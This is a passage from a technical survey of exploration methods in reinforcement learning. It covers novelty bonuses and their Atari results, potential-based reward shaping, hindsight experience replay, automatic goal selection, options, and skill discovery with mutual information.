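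*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* uses the original search, with its saved states, to find faults in simulated systems. The search is well suited to this because an engineer can learn from a single sequence of events that makes a system fail, even if no policy could reproduce it under random conditions.

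## When bonuses help the task and when they harm it

Scores on Montezuma's Revenge range from zero to well over a million, but the agents did not all play under the same conditions. In the table, "saved states" means the program could jump back to a stored point in the game, and "game knowledge" means someone wrote code for this game in particular. The scores for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, come from *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021).

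| Method | Average score | Training frames | Sticky actions | Saved states | Game knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, successor-representation bonus | 1,395 | 100 million | Yes | No | No |
| DQN, CTS pseudo-counts | 2,942 | 100 million | Yes | No | No |
| Rainbow with RND, CTS or PixelCNN | about 5,000 each | 200 million | Yes | No | No |
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | 1.97 billion | Yes | No | No |
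| PPO, RND, 128 copies of the game | 8,152 | 1.97 billion | Yes | No | No |
| PPO, RND, 1,024 copies | 10,070 | 16 billion | Yes | No | No |
| MEME | above 4,753 | at most 390 million | No | No | No |
| Go-Explore (2019), image cells | 43,763 | several billion | Not in the search | Yes | No |
| Go-Explore (2019), game-specific cells | 666,474 | several billion | Not in the search | Yes | Yes |

The first six rows share the same rules, and RND has the highest average among them, at 10,070. Ecoffet and colleagues cited 11,618 as the best result with sticky actions before Go-Explore. The six rows still differ in learning algorithm and training time, so only a comparison of the two PPO rows with 1.97 billion frames isolates the effect of a bonus.

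Newer papers still mix these conditions. *TopoExplore* (2026) runs the Go-Explore search without sticky actions and reads its cells from the console's memory, but the settings it takes from RND include sticky actions. Training time also varies. Hou and colleagues stopped training their version of Never Give Up after 50 million steps because it was taking days. It had not scored a point, while the original averaged 10,400.

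A high score can also come from a bug. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one in the room with the torch. If the explorer jumps from the rope onto the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so an agent can repeat this forever without exploring further. Visiting many rooms doesn't guarantee that an agent finishes the level either. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), finishing the first level requires visits to at least 15 of its 24 rooms. The pseudo-count agent of 2016 visited that many without finishing it.

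### The same bonuses on one agent

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested four bonuses separately on the same Rainbow agent: CTS and PixelCNN pseudo-counts, ICM and RND. They also tested Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration alone and with NoisyNets, which adds learned amounts of random noise to the network's weights instead of giving a bonus. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and then used the same settings in 60 Atari games.

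The bonuses clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge, though RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts. On the other six games with sparse rewards, the bonuses had no visible advantage over ε-greedy, which was clearly best in Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by about as much. The table shows a few of the averages after 50 million frames.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | NoisyNets |
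|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 2,493 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 904 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,220 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 4,433 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,589 |
| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 | 64 |

Tuning on a single game might explain the poor results on other games, so the researchers retuned CTS and RND on five easier games. Scores rose in those five, but not in other easy games. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

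Rainbow may need a bonus less than DQN did. It replays surprising experiences more often than others, so it can learn from a rare reward without finding it repeatedly. In RND's original experiments, PPO without a bonus scored 0 in Venture, whereas Rainbow with ε-greedy reached 1,460 in the table above. That supports the researchers' view that better learning algorithms, rather than better bonuses, account for much of the progress on these games.

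Defenders of bonuses can point to techniques the study left out. In the 2019 version, Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledged that they had used RND's bonus without other techniques that were critical to RND's published score. They also left out the Monte Carlo return, which pseudo-counts had needed on the hardest games. They expected such techniques to help other bonuses too, but did not test this.

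Scores in two of the six other hard games also provide little information about exploration. After 50 million frames, every method scored below zero in Pitfall! and between 33 and 34 in Freeway. The Pitfall! result shows only that all these methods failed, and Never Give Up later averaged 8,400 there. In Private Eye, by contrast, ICM averaged 12,156 after the same number of frames, compared with 128 for ε-greedy.

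Still, PPO, like Rainbow, showed no overall benefit from a bonus. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared PPO with and without RND in 61 Atari games. On average across the games, PPO with RND had a 49% chance of scoring higher than PPO alone, with a confidence interval of 46% to 52%.

### How a bonus changes what is optimal

An agent that learns from the sum of two rewards may get the highest return by ignoring one of them. Suppose a goal five steps away gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while staying put gives a bonus of 0.02 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking to the goal is worth 0.99⁴ = 0.96. Staying put forever is worth 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, so the agent never goes to the goal. If the bonus is 0.005, staying put is worth 0.5, so the agent goes to the goal.

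The right weight for a bonus therefore depends on the size and distance of rewards the agent hasn't found yet. It also depends on the learning algorithm. Ali Taïga and colleagues got the best results for CTS on Rainbow with a weight of 0.0005, a hundredth of the weight Bellemare and colleagues used with Double DQN.

Novelty bonuses usually fade, which limits the harm they do, but some parts of an environment keep looking new. Chen and colleagues built a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where dots appeared in random places in every episode. The dots kept producing RND bonuses, and the RND agent collected less reward at the goal than an agent without a bonus.

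### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward in 1999 that never changes which policies are optimal. A designer gives each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

whenever it moves from s to s′. Suppose one place has a potential of 1 and all others have 0, with γ = 0.99. Entering that place gives 0.99. Staying there costs 0.01 per step, and leaving costs 1. The discounted cost of staying forever is 0.99, exactly what the agent gained by entering, and leaving at any time cancels the gain as well.

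In general, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted sum reduces to −φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent receives this amount whatever it does, provided that states which end an episode have a potential of zero. The extra reward can therefore guide learning without changing the ranking of policies, a property called policy invariance.

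Novelty bonuses don't fit this form, because a state becomes less novel as the agent revisits it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) solved this by including the agent's whole history in the state. In the resulting Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), a learning algorithm is itself a policy, since it chooses an action for every possible history.

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a learner's state into two parts. The value of opportunity is the return an optimal learner could expect from its current position if it had only its initial beliefs. The value of information is the extra return it can expect because of what it has observed. Seeing a new section of a maze has a positive value of information even if the section is empty, because the learner no longer has to search it, while seeing static on a television has none.

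When the potential φ(h) depends on the history h, the extra reward at each step is γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h′ is the history after the step. Lidayan and colleagues proved that an extra reward preserves the best learning algorithm in every BAMDP if and only if it has this form. This result matters most when an outer program trains the learning algorithm itself.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, a weaker guarantee holds if the potential also has an upper limit and never falls. Such a potential can rise noticeably only a limited number of times. After the last such rise, any policy that is optimal for the combined reward is also nearly optimal for the task.

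In one example, an agent chooses among 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, worth 10 per pull. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and the bonus for each pull is γ times the new potential minus the old one. With γ = 0.9, the bonus for an untried lever is 0.9 higher than for a familiar one. Once the agent has tried them all, every pull adds the same 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, so only the real reward distinguishes the levers. A DQN agent with this bonus tried more levers than one without it and still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time.

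Another agent received ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls as a bonus. Always pulling the right lever earns 10 per pull and no bonus. Rotating through ten levers, including the right one, earns an average of 1 from the task plus a bonus of 10 × ln 10, or about 23. In the experiment, this agent kept switching between the right lever and others.

The researchers also tested Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach a flag. A reward for distance from the bottom taught the PPO agent to avoid the flag, because reaching it ended the episode and stopped the extra reward. When they used the same distance as a potential, the agent no longer avoided the flag but learned no faster than without shaping. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far sped up learning and still led the agent to the flag.

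Lidayan and colleagues explain how to convert curiosity bonuses to this form by hand. But the guarantee applies only after the potential has almost stopped rising, and it includes no bound on how long that takes. It also doesn't ensure that the agent explores well or finds the optimal policy.

### Playing with skulls and laser gates

An exploration bonus can still affect an agent's behavior after the agent has learned to score. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behavior in Pitfall!.

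Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous situations keep earning a high bonus because they are hard to reach, and so are rarer in the agent's past experience than safer ones. In a recorded game, many peaks in the bonus did occur when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, but the researchers did not test the explanation directly. RND's intrinsic return also continues after "game over", so an agent with no more points within reach has less to lose by dying.

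### Fading, separating and constraining the bonus

One remedy is to reduce the bonus over time, as DQN does with ε. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a version of RND whose bonus weight fell on a fixed schedule did better across Atari than ordinary RND. But some games needed more exploration late in training. In Carnival, for example, the score of their own method jumped near the end, just as the method increased the bonus weight.

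Another approach is to train separate policies for exploring and for scoring, as Never Give Up and Agent57 do. Chen and colleagues tested a method of this kind that keeps the exploring policy close to the scoring one. In the games where RND beat plain PPO, their method averaged 1.5 on a scale relative to PPO's scores, compared with 385 for RND. The confidence interval for RND runs from 86 to 757, so a few games probably dominate these averages. The result is also weak evidence about Never Give Up, which trains its policies differently.

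Chen and colleagues' own method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), turns the problem into a constraint. The agent should collect as much total reward as possible, but only with policies that earn as much extrinsic reward as the best policy for the task. Nobody knows that best policy in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on extrinsic reward alone and uses it for comparison. The first policy maximizes

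(1 + α) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

If the first policy earns less extrinsic reward than the second, α rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more, α falls and the bonus counts for more. On the map with the moving dots, α fell until the agent found the goal, then later rose.

EIPO with RND had a 65% chance of beating PPO without a bonus, while RND alone had a 49% chance. EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating the version with a fading bonus. On the games where RND helps, its average was about the same as RND's. In a smaller set of games, it also beat RND with a weight tuned for each game, which suggests that no constant weight is as good as one that changes during training. The gains were less consistent when the researchers replaced RND with ICM.

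### Schedules found by evolution

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) used evolutionary algorithms to find how bonus weights should change during training. The agent received the task reward plus three bonuses: one for any action that changed its position, direction or what it carried, one for rarely visited states, and one for being close to the goal. Each schedule of weights consisted of 15 numbers. The program trained a PPO agent with each candidate schedule, kept the schedules that led to the highest task reward, and varied them to produce new candidates.

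In a small MiniGrid puzzle with a key and a locked door, the four evolutionary algorithms found schedules that averaged between 0.672 and 0.744 over ten runs, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. In a second puzzle, the best schedule averaged 0.902, compared with 0.871 for the task reward alone, but two of the algorithms found schedules that averaged 0.266 and scored zero in seven of the ten runs. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test these differences for statistical significance.

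With constant, equal weights on the three bonuses, the agent scored zero in both puzzles. As in the example of the goal five steps away, this is probably because two of the bonuses never fade and the agent loses them when it finishes the puzzle. All the evolved schedules gave novelty the most weight at the start of training. The best schedule for the first puzzle later shifted weight towards the bonus for being close to the goal, which the program can compute only because it already has the goal's location.

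## Choosing goals and learning from missed ones

An agent can also explore without a novelty bonus, by learning to reach many different goals. A goal can be a complete state, such as one arrangement of a puzzle, or a single property of the state, such as the position of a box.

A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) chooses actions based on the current state s and a goal g. The policy-based version of Go-Explore used one to return to its archived cells. The matching value function Q(s, a, g) estimates the return for taking action a in state s and then pursuing g. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network to estimate these values for all goals and called it a universal value function approximator.

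In the corridor with cells A, B and C, suppose reaching the current goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. If the goal is C, stepping right from B is worth 1 and stepping left is worth 0.81. If the goal is A, stepping left is worth 1 and stepping right is worth 0, because entering C ends the episode. A network that learns both sets of values can also estimate values for goals it has never practised. But it needs some successes to learn from, and it may never reach a distant goal.

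### Learning from a missed goal

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with a puzzle of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and each episode has a random starting arrangement and a random target. The agent receives −1 at every step until the bits match the target. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion arrangements, so an ordinary agent will almost certainly never see any other reward. A novelty bonus does not help, because the agent already visits many different arrangements and there are too many to cover.

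Their method, HER, uses hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at the state the agent did reach:

1. The agent pursues a goal for one episode.
2. The program stores every step with that goal and the reward the agent received.
3. It stores a second copy of every step, with the goal replaced by the episode's final state and the reward recalculated.
4. The agent trains on random samples from both sets.

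Suppose the agent starts at 0000 with the target 1110, and its four flips lead to 0100, 0101, 0001 and 0011. Every reward is −1. In the second copy of the episode, the target is 0011, so the last flip earns 0, and the agent learns that flipping the third bit of 0001 leads to 0011. After many such episodes, the network can learn the general rule of flipping whichever bits differ from the target.

The agent chose these flips while pursuing a different target, so the method needs an algorithm that can learn from such data, such as DQN. The relabelled records are still accurate because the target affects which bits the agent flips, but not the result of a flip. DQN alone solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits (8,192 arrangements), and adding relabelling raised this to 50 bits (about 10¹⁵ arrangements).

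*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) extends the idea to algorithms that learn a policy directly. Agents solved a similar 8-bit puzzle even without hindsight. One version with hindsight solved it more than 400 training batches earlier, but its policy later deteriorated.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a target in the air. The arm received a reward of −1 at every step unless the object was at the target. DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous movements, learned none of the three tasks. With a count-based bonus, it made some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly.

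The choice of substitute goals mattered most for the sliding task, which only the best rule nearly solved. That rule gave each step four or eight substitute goals, picked at random from states that the arm reached later in the same episode. With more than eight, performance dropped because too few of the stored steps still had their original goal.

Rewards for bringing the object closer to the target did not work, with or without relabelling. These rewards penalised the arm for moving the box the wrong way, and in some experiments it learned not to touch the box. The lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials on a real robot, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with small random errors in the observations.

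### Relabelling does not choose where to go

For the lifting task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, because the arm otherwise failed to learn. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out this head start, and HER then failed every time. If the arm never lifts the box, every substitute goal is on the table, so the arm only gets better at pushing. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the head start was unnecessary if some of the original targets were on the table, which suggests that the choice of goals can serve the same purpose.

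Suppose an agent in the combination lock always has the end of the lock as its goal, and a failed episode gets as far as position 3. Relabelling teaches the agent how to reach position 3. In the next episode, however, its goal is again the end, for which it has no successful examples, so it may not go back to position 3. An agent that chose position 3 as its next goal could return there and then test the next choice.

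### When luck decides the outcome

Relabelling can also mislead an agent when outcomes are random. Suppose a careful throw hits target X half the time, while a wild throw lands on one of ten targets at random. If a throw misses X, its relabelled copy counts as a hit on another target. The relabelled copies for X therefore contain only hits, so both kinds of throw look certain to hit X.

The copies with the original goal correct this only partly. Say the agent has aimed 100 throws of each kind at X and another 2,000 wild throws at other targets, and a wild throw hits X 10% of the time. About 200 of those 2,000 land on X by luck and are recorded as hits. For X, the agent then has 100 hits in 150 records of careful throws (67%) and 220 hits in 310 records of wild throws (71%), so it will choose the wild throw.

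*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs environments in which HER learns the wrong action in this way, and proves that HER has no such bias in deterministic environments. This helps explain HER's success with simulated robots, which usually respond to the same action in the same way. *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by reweighting the relabelled data, and reports higher success rates in several environments with randomness.

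### Which goals to practise

A designer can write a list of goals or ask a language model for one, but an agent can also choose goals based on its own experience. Researchers have tried several rules for how the agent should choose.

Goal GAN, which Carlos Florensa, David Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps goals of intermediate difficulty, such as those the agent reaches in 10% to 90% of attempts. A generative network learns to propose similar goals, and the process repeats as the agent improves. A simulated four-legged robot trained this way learned to reach targets throughout a U-shaped maze faster than one that practised with targets drawn evenly from the whole maze.

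**Rarity.** Skew-Fit, by Vitchyr Pong and colleagues (2019), favours states the agent has rarely reached. It trains a generative model on past states, weighting each by p^α, where p is the state's estimated probability and α is between −1 and 0. It then draws goals from the model. If the agent has spent 90% of its time in one room and 10% in another, the two rooms supply 75% and 25% of the goals with α = −0.5, and half each with α = −1. Using this method and camera images, a real robot learned to open a door without a reward designed for the task.

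Oudeyer's group calls agents that set and pursue their own goals "autotelic". Its CURIOUS agent (2019) uses learning progress, described earlier as a reward, to choose what to practise. It favours the kinds of goal where its success rate has recently changed most, whether up or down. A fall from 80% to 50% counts as much as a rise from 20% to 50%, so the agent returns to skills it is losing. In a simulated robot-arm task, it moved on to harder goals as it learned and spent little time on impossible ones.

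**The edge of the known region.** Go-Explore returns to rarely explored cells. *Planning Goals for Exploration* simulates the agent's attempt to reach each candidate goal and uses Plan2Explore's ensemble disagreement to estimate how much the agent could learn by exploring from where it would end up. When the researchers replaced this estimate with RND, a simulated four-legged robot still explored its environment, but less well. They suspect that Plan2Explore works better because it collects the data the world model needs, and a better model leads to better goals.

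These rules differ in how they handle goals that depend on luck. If the goal is for a coin to land heads, the success rate stays at about 50%, so Goal GAN would keep proposing it. A rule that favors goals where competence is changing would soon drop it. A rule that favors rare goals would keep choosing pictures on a noisy television, because every one of them is rare.

### One distant goal and no bonus

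Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, used no such rule. Their agent pursues the same difficult goal in every episode. It is given an observation of what success looks like and receives no reward, even if it reaches the goal. The researchers had expected this to work poorly.

They tested it on three robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each robot task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. The agent first put a lid on a box after 3,197 attempts on average, moved a block into a bin after 9,329, reached the end of the maze after 11,724, and put a peg into a hole after 15,895. Before its first success with the block, it had learned to move its hand, then to push the block, and then to pick it up.

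The agent did better than a version that practised a list of easy, medium and hard goals written by people. An ordinary algorithm with HER rarely reached any of the four goals, although it received a reward for reaching them. Liu and colleagues did not compare their agent with Goal GAN or Skew-Fit.

The learning algorithm, contrastive reinforcement learning, represents each state as a vector ψ(s) and each state-action pair as a vector φ(s, a). It learns these vectors so that φ(s, a) matches the ψ of states that came later in the same episode better than the ψ of states from elsewhere, so failed episodes are useful training data, as with relabelling. The policy then favours actions whose φ best matches the goal's ψ.

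### Why the agent keeps moving

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They show that, under certain assumptions, the policy maximises an implicit reward equal to the similarity between ψ(s) and ψ(g), where g is the goal. Before training, ψ is nearly the same for all states, so every state looks like the goal.

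Suppose the goal's ψ is (1, 0) and two nearby states have (0.9, 0.44) and (0.9, −0.44), so both have a similarity of 0.9 to the goal. Only the second number distinguishes the two states, so training pushes it further from zero. Each vector must keep a length of 1, so the first number shrinks. The states move towards (0, 1) and (0, −1), where their similarity to the goal is zero.

Places the agent has visited without finding the goal therefore become less attractive, while unvisited places still look similar to the goal. Once the agent reaches the goal, training also matches the goal to the steps before it, so similarity rises along the successful route and the agent starts to repeat it. Bastankhah and colleagues compare this to R-MAX, which also treats every state optimistically until it has data.

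They tested the explanation by changing ψ directly. When they gave a patch of a four-room maze the same ψ as the goal, the agent made detours to the patch even on its way to the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite ψ, the agent avoided that room. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the agent also explored without a neural network, using a table with 16 numbers per state. A table that stored only the similarity between each pair of states needed about 100 times as much data.

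The researchers also compared the agent with PPO plus RND in a noisy-TV test. In one room of a four-room maze, an extra number in the observation changed randomly at every step. In another version, the agent could change this number, but doing so did not help it reach the goal. The table shows the share of possible combinations of position and extra number that each agent visited in 300,000 steps.

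| Maze | Combinations | Single-goal agent | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra number | 121 | 90% | 82% |
| Random number in one room | 371 | 36% | 91% |
| Number the agent controls | 1,331 | 40% | 65% |

High coverage is wasteful in the last two rows because most of the extra combinations are irrelevant to the goal. RND spent two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. The effect on task success was much smaller. Without noise, the single-goal agent succeeded in 98% of episodes and RND in 90%, and noise lowered these rates by about 8% and 11%. The single-goal agent also had information about the goal's appearance from the start, whereas RND had to reach the goal to learn about it.

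The method is less reliable when the goal is impossible. Liu and colleagues' agent got stuck on the way to an unreachable point in a maze and left many places unexplored. In Bastankhah and colleagues' simplified version, the agent eventually covered the whole maze and then wandered at random. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses similar features to compute an exploration reward for agents without a goal, and reports effective exploration in a large grid with a noisy region.

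### A frontier borrowed from search

Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober (2026), in *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, combine one main goal with subgoals at the edge of the known region. In each episode, their agent, SIERL, first heads for a subgoal and then for the main goal. If it comes across a new state on the way to the subgoal, it may switch to the main goal immediately.

To find the edge, the program gives each state a familiarity of N/(N + 1), where N is the number of visits, and multiplies these values along the route to a place. If the route has ten states with nine visits each, the place has a familiarity of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With 99 visits each, the figure is about 0.90. The program drops places above a set threshold, because the agent already knows how to reach them. Among the rest, it favours those with more visits and those on a short estimated route from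 the start to the main goal, much as route-planning programs choose where to search next.

In small grid worlds, SIERL reached the main goal about as reliably as an agent with a novelty bonus when the route was a narrow hallway, but less reliably in a maze of four rooms. But when the researchers set random goals in the two larger environments, SIERL beat every method they compared it with, including HER. Choosing subgoals at random from the edge made SIERL clearly worse at reaching the main goal in the four-room maze.

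SIERL needs exact visit counts, and its familiarity threshold depends on the size of the environment. Sotirchos and colleagues suggest pseudo-counts for larger problems.

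## Long actions and skills learned without reward

An agent that has learned to reach a goal can treat the whole trip as one decision. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalized such courses of action as options, which can last several steps. An option consists of a set of states where the agent may start it, a policy for choosing actions while it lasts, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping after each step. "Walk to the door" is an option that can start anywhere in a room and ends at the door. An ordinary action is an option that always ends after one step.

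### Ten steps at a time

Suppose an agent in the 20-choice combination lock can press left or right, either once or for ten steps. It picks one of these four options at random whenever the previous one ends. If "right" is the good action at every position, the agent opens the lock in about one in nine episodes, compared with about one in a million if it can only choose single presses.

If the good action instead alternates between left and right, a ten-step option fails at its second step unless its first step has already opened the lock. The agent has to make 19 choices in a row where only one of the four options is correct, and it opens the lock only about once in 550 billion episodes. The long options make success about half a million times rarer. They help only if they match how the environment works, so much of the research on options concerns how to obtain them.

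### Goals from an object detector

In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) built an agent called h-DQN from two deep Q-networks. The meta-controller chooses a goal and learns from the game score. The controller chooses the actions to reach that goal. When it succeeds, it receives an intrinsic reward and the meta-controller chooses the next goal.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the goals were objects on the screen, such as ladders, doors and the key. The researchers built an object detector and gave the controller an extra image marking the chosen object's location. They trained the controller on random goals for about 2.3 million steps, then trained both networks together for another 2 million. The agent learned to take the key (100 points) and open a door (300 points), while DQN scored 0.

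The object detector made exploration much easier, because it reduced a screen of pixels to a short list of places that included the key and the door. The result shows that an agent can learn to combine useful goals when it doesn't have to find them itself. Kulkarni and colleagues say that finishing the game would also require automatic object discovery, a short-term memory and a way to interrupt an option.

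They also tested the idea without a detector, on a chain of six states where every state could be a goal. The agent starts next to the exit and receives a reward of 1 if it visits the far end before leaving, and 0.01 otherwise. When it tries to move towards the far end, it moves backwards half the time. Ordinary Q-learning settled at 0.01, while the two-level agent averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always heads for the far end gets there only one time in five.

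### Options from a map of the environment

*A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) derives options from how states connect. It treats states as points in a network, linked by transitions, and describes the network with a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every state. For the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, these numbers change slowly from one state to the next, so the states with the highest and lowest numbers tend to be far apart.

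For a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, one eigenvector is (−1, 0, 1). Instead of a task reward, the agent receives the change in its cell's entry as intrinsic reward, so each step right earns 1 and each step left earns −1. The agent can also terminate the option, which is its best choice at C because it has nothing more to gain there. The result is an option for walking to C, called an eigenoption. Reversing the signs gives an option for walking to A. Another eigenvector, (1, −2, 1), gives options for leaving the middle and returning to it.

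Yuu Jinnai and colleagues introduced covering options in 2019 to reduce the cover time, which is how long an agent acting at random takes to visit every state. Each option connects two states, one where a slowly changing eigenvector is highest and one where it is lowest. In a long corridor, the agent can then go from one end to the other with a single decision.

An agent can map only the states it has already visited, so these methods work best in rounds. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) builds on a method that collects data, learns the eigenvectors, turns one into an option, and uses it to collect data from further away. The paper reports that this method covers environments with different layouts very effectively, and that the agent learns to maximise the task reward faster, even when the time spent discovering the options is included.

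### Repeating a random action

*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) tests a much simpler set of options. Its rule, εz-greedy, follows the agent's usual policy with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, it picks a random action and repeats it for n steps, where the probability of each n is proportional to 1/n². About 61% of these options last one step, 6% last at least ten, and 0.6% last at least a hundred. By contrast, an agent picking independently among 18 joystick actions would pick the same one ten times in a row only about once in 200 billion tries.

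Most repetitions are short, which leaves the agent time to use what it has learned, but an occasional long one takes it far from its usual path. Biologists have described similar search patterns, called Lévy flights, in foraging animals.

The researchers added the rule to R2D2 and Rainbow and tested both on 57 Atari games without sticky actions. The table scales scores so that random play is 0 and average human play is 1. The human gap is the average shortfall below 1, counting games with scores above 1 as zero.

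| Agent | Training frames | Median score | Human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 30 billion | 16.44 | 0.102 |
| R2D2 with RND | 30 billion | 11.14 | 0.151 |
| R2D2 with bootstrapped heads | 30 billion | 16.62 | 0.096 |
| R2D2 with εz-greedy | 30 billion | 17.77 | 0.077 |
| Rainbow with ε-greedy | 200 million | 2.26 | 0.143 |
| Rainbow with CTS pseudo-counts | 200 million | 1.73 | 0.150 |
| Rainbow with εz-greedy | 200 million | 2.30 | 0.130 |

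RND and pseudo-counts often beat εz-greedy on the hard-exploration games, but they lowered scores on many of the other games. With Rainbow, εz-greedy improved only slightly on ε-greedy, and Dabney and colleagues ran each R2D2 agent only three times. R2D2 had a higher mean score with RND (42.17) than with εz-greedy (40.16), though a few games with huge scores can dominate a mean.

εz-greedy has no learned skills, goals or second network, so its results suggest that part of the benefit of hierarchy comes from sticking with a choice for several steps. In 2019, Ofir Nachum and colleagues similarly attributed most of the benefit of hierarchy in experiments with simulated robots to better exploration, and found that simpler exploration methods could compete with hierarchical agents. The skills a hierarchical agent learns may therefore contribute little to its advantage over ε-greedy, so comparing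 it with an agent that repeats random actions is a fairer test.

Repeating an action stops helping when its effect differs from state to state. In the standard version of DeepSea, where the same action is correct at every step, εz-greedy learned much faster than ε-greedy. Shuffling the effects of the two actions separately in each state removed this advantage. An option with a learned policy could still help there, because it can choose a different action in each state.

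### Influence as a reward

An agent without a task also needs a way to decide which long actions are worth learning. One approach uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. If an agent presses one of four buttons at random, an observer has two bits of uncertainty about which one it pressed. If each button lights its own lamp, seeing the lamps removes all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information is two bits. If the lamps light up at random, the mutual information is zero.

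Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the highest mutual information an agent can create between its next actions and a later observation. A robot in the middle of a floor that can step in four directions has an empowerment of two bits for a single step. In a corner, two of the four moves leave it in place, so it has only three possible outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A reward for empowerment therefore draws the robot towards open space. However, empowerment measures influence rather than knowledge, so an agent can maximise it while skipping the one useful observation, as in the example of the alarm machine described earlier.

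### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied mutual information to whole behaviors. Their method, DIAYN, draws a random label z at the start of each episode and gives it to the policy as an extra input. The policy's behavior for a given label is a skill. Training maximises

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

where S, A and Z stand for the states, actions and labels. The first term is high if the states reveal which skill the agent is using. The second rewards variety in the actions of all the skills together. The third penalises skills that differ only in their actions, such as gripping a cup with more or less force when the cup doesn't move.

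The sum equals H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z). DIAYN picks all labels with equal probability, so H(Z) is constant. To reduce H(Z | S), the program trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability q(z | s) of each label from the current state. The agent's reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. The last term, H(A | S, Z), comes from a learning algorithm that also rewards random actions.

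With ten skills, p(z) is 0.1. If the discriminator assigns every skill the same probability, the correct one gets 0.1 and the reward is zero. The reward rises to log 9, or 2.20, when the correct skill's probability is 0.9, and reaches its maximum of log 10, or 2.30, when it is 1.

The reward depends on whether the discriminator can tell the skills apart, not on how much they differ. Suppose a robot stands still and bends one knee to ten slightly different angles, one for each skill. If the discriminator can distinguish the angles, every skill earns 2.30 at every step. Running in ten different directions earns no more, and it earns less at first, while the robot is still near the starting point.

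Eysenbach and colleagues anticipated this problem and expected the reward for random actions to reduce it. If the robot's movements are partly random, skills with similar postures become hard to tell apart, so the skills have to move further apart. In their experiments, simulated robots learned to run, hop and do flips without any task reward. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk in curves, though never in a straight line. But randomness only forces the skills far enough apart for the discriminator to distinguish them, which may not be very far.

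The researchers then chose the skill that scored highest on a task and trained it further with the task reward. On three simulated robots, this was faster than starting with random weights, though the comparison did not count the steps the agent had spent learning its skills.

### How many tasks such skills can cover

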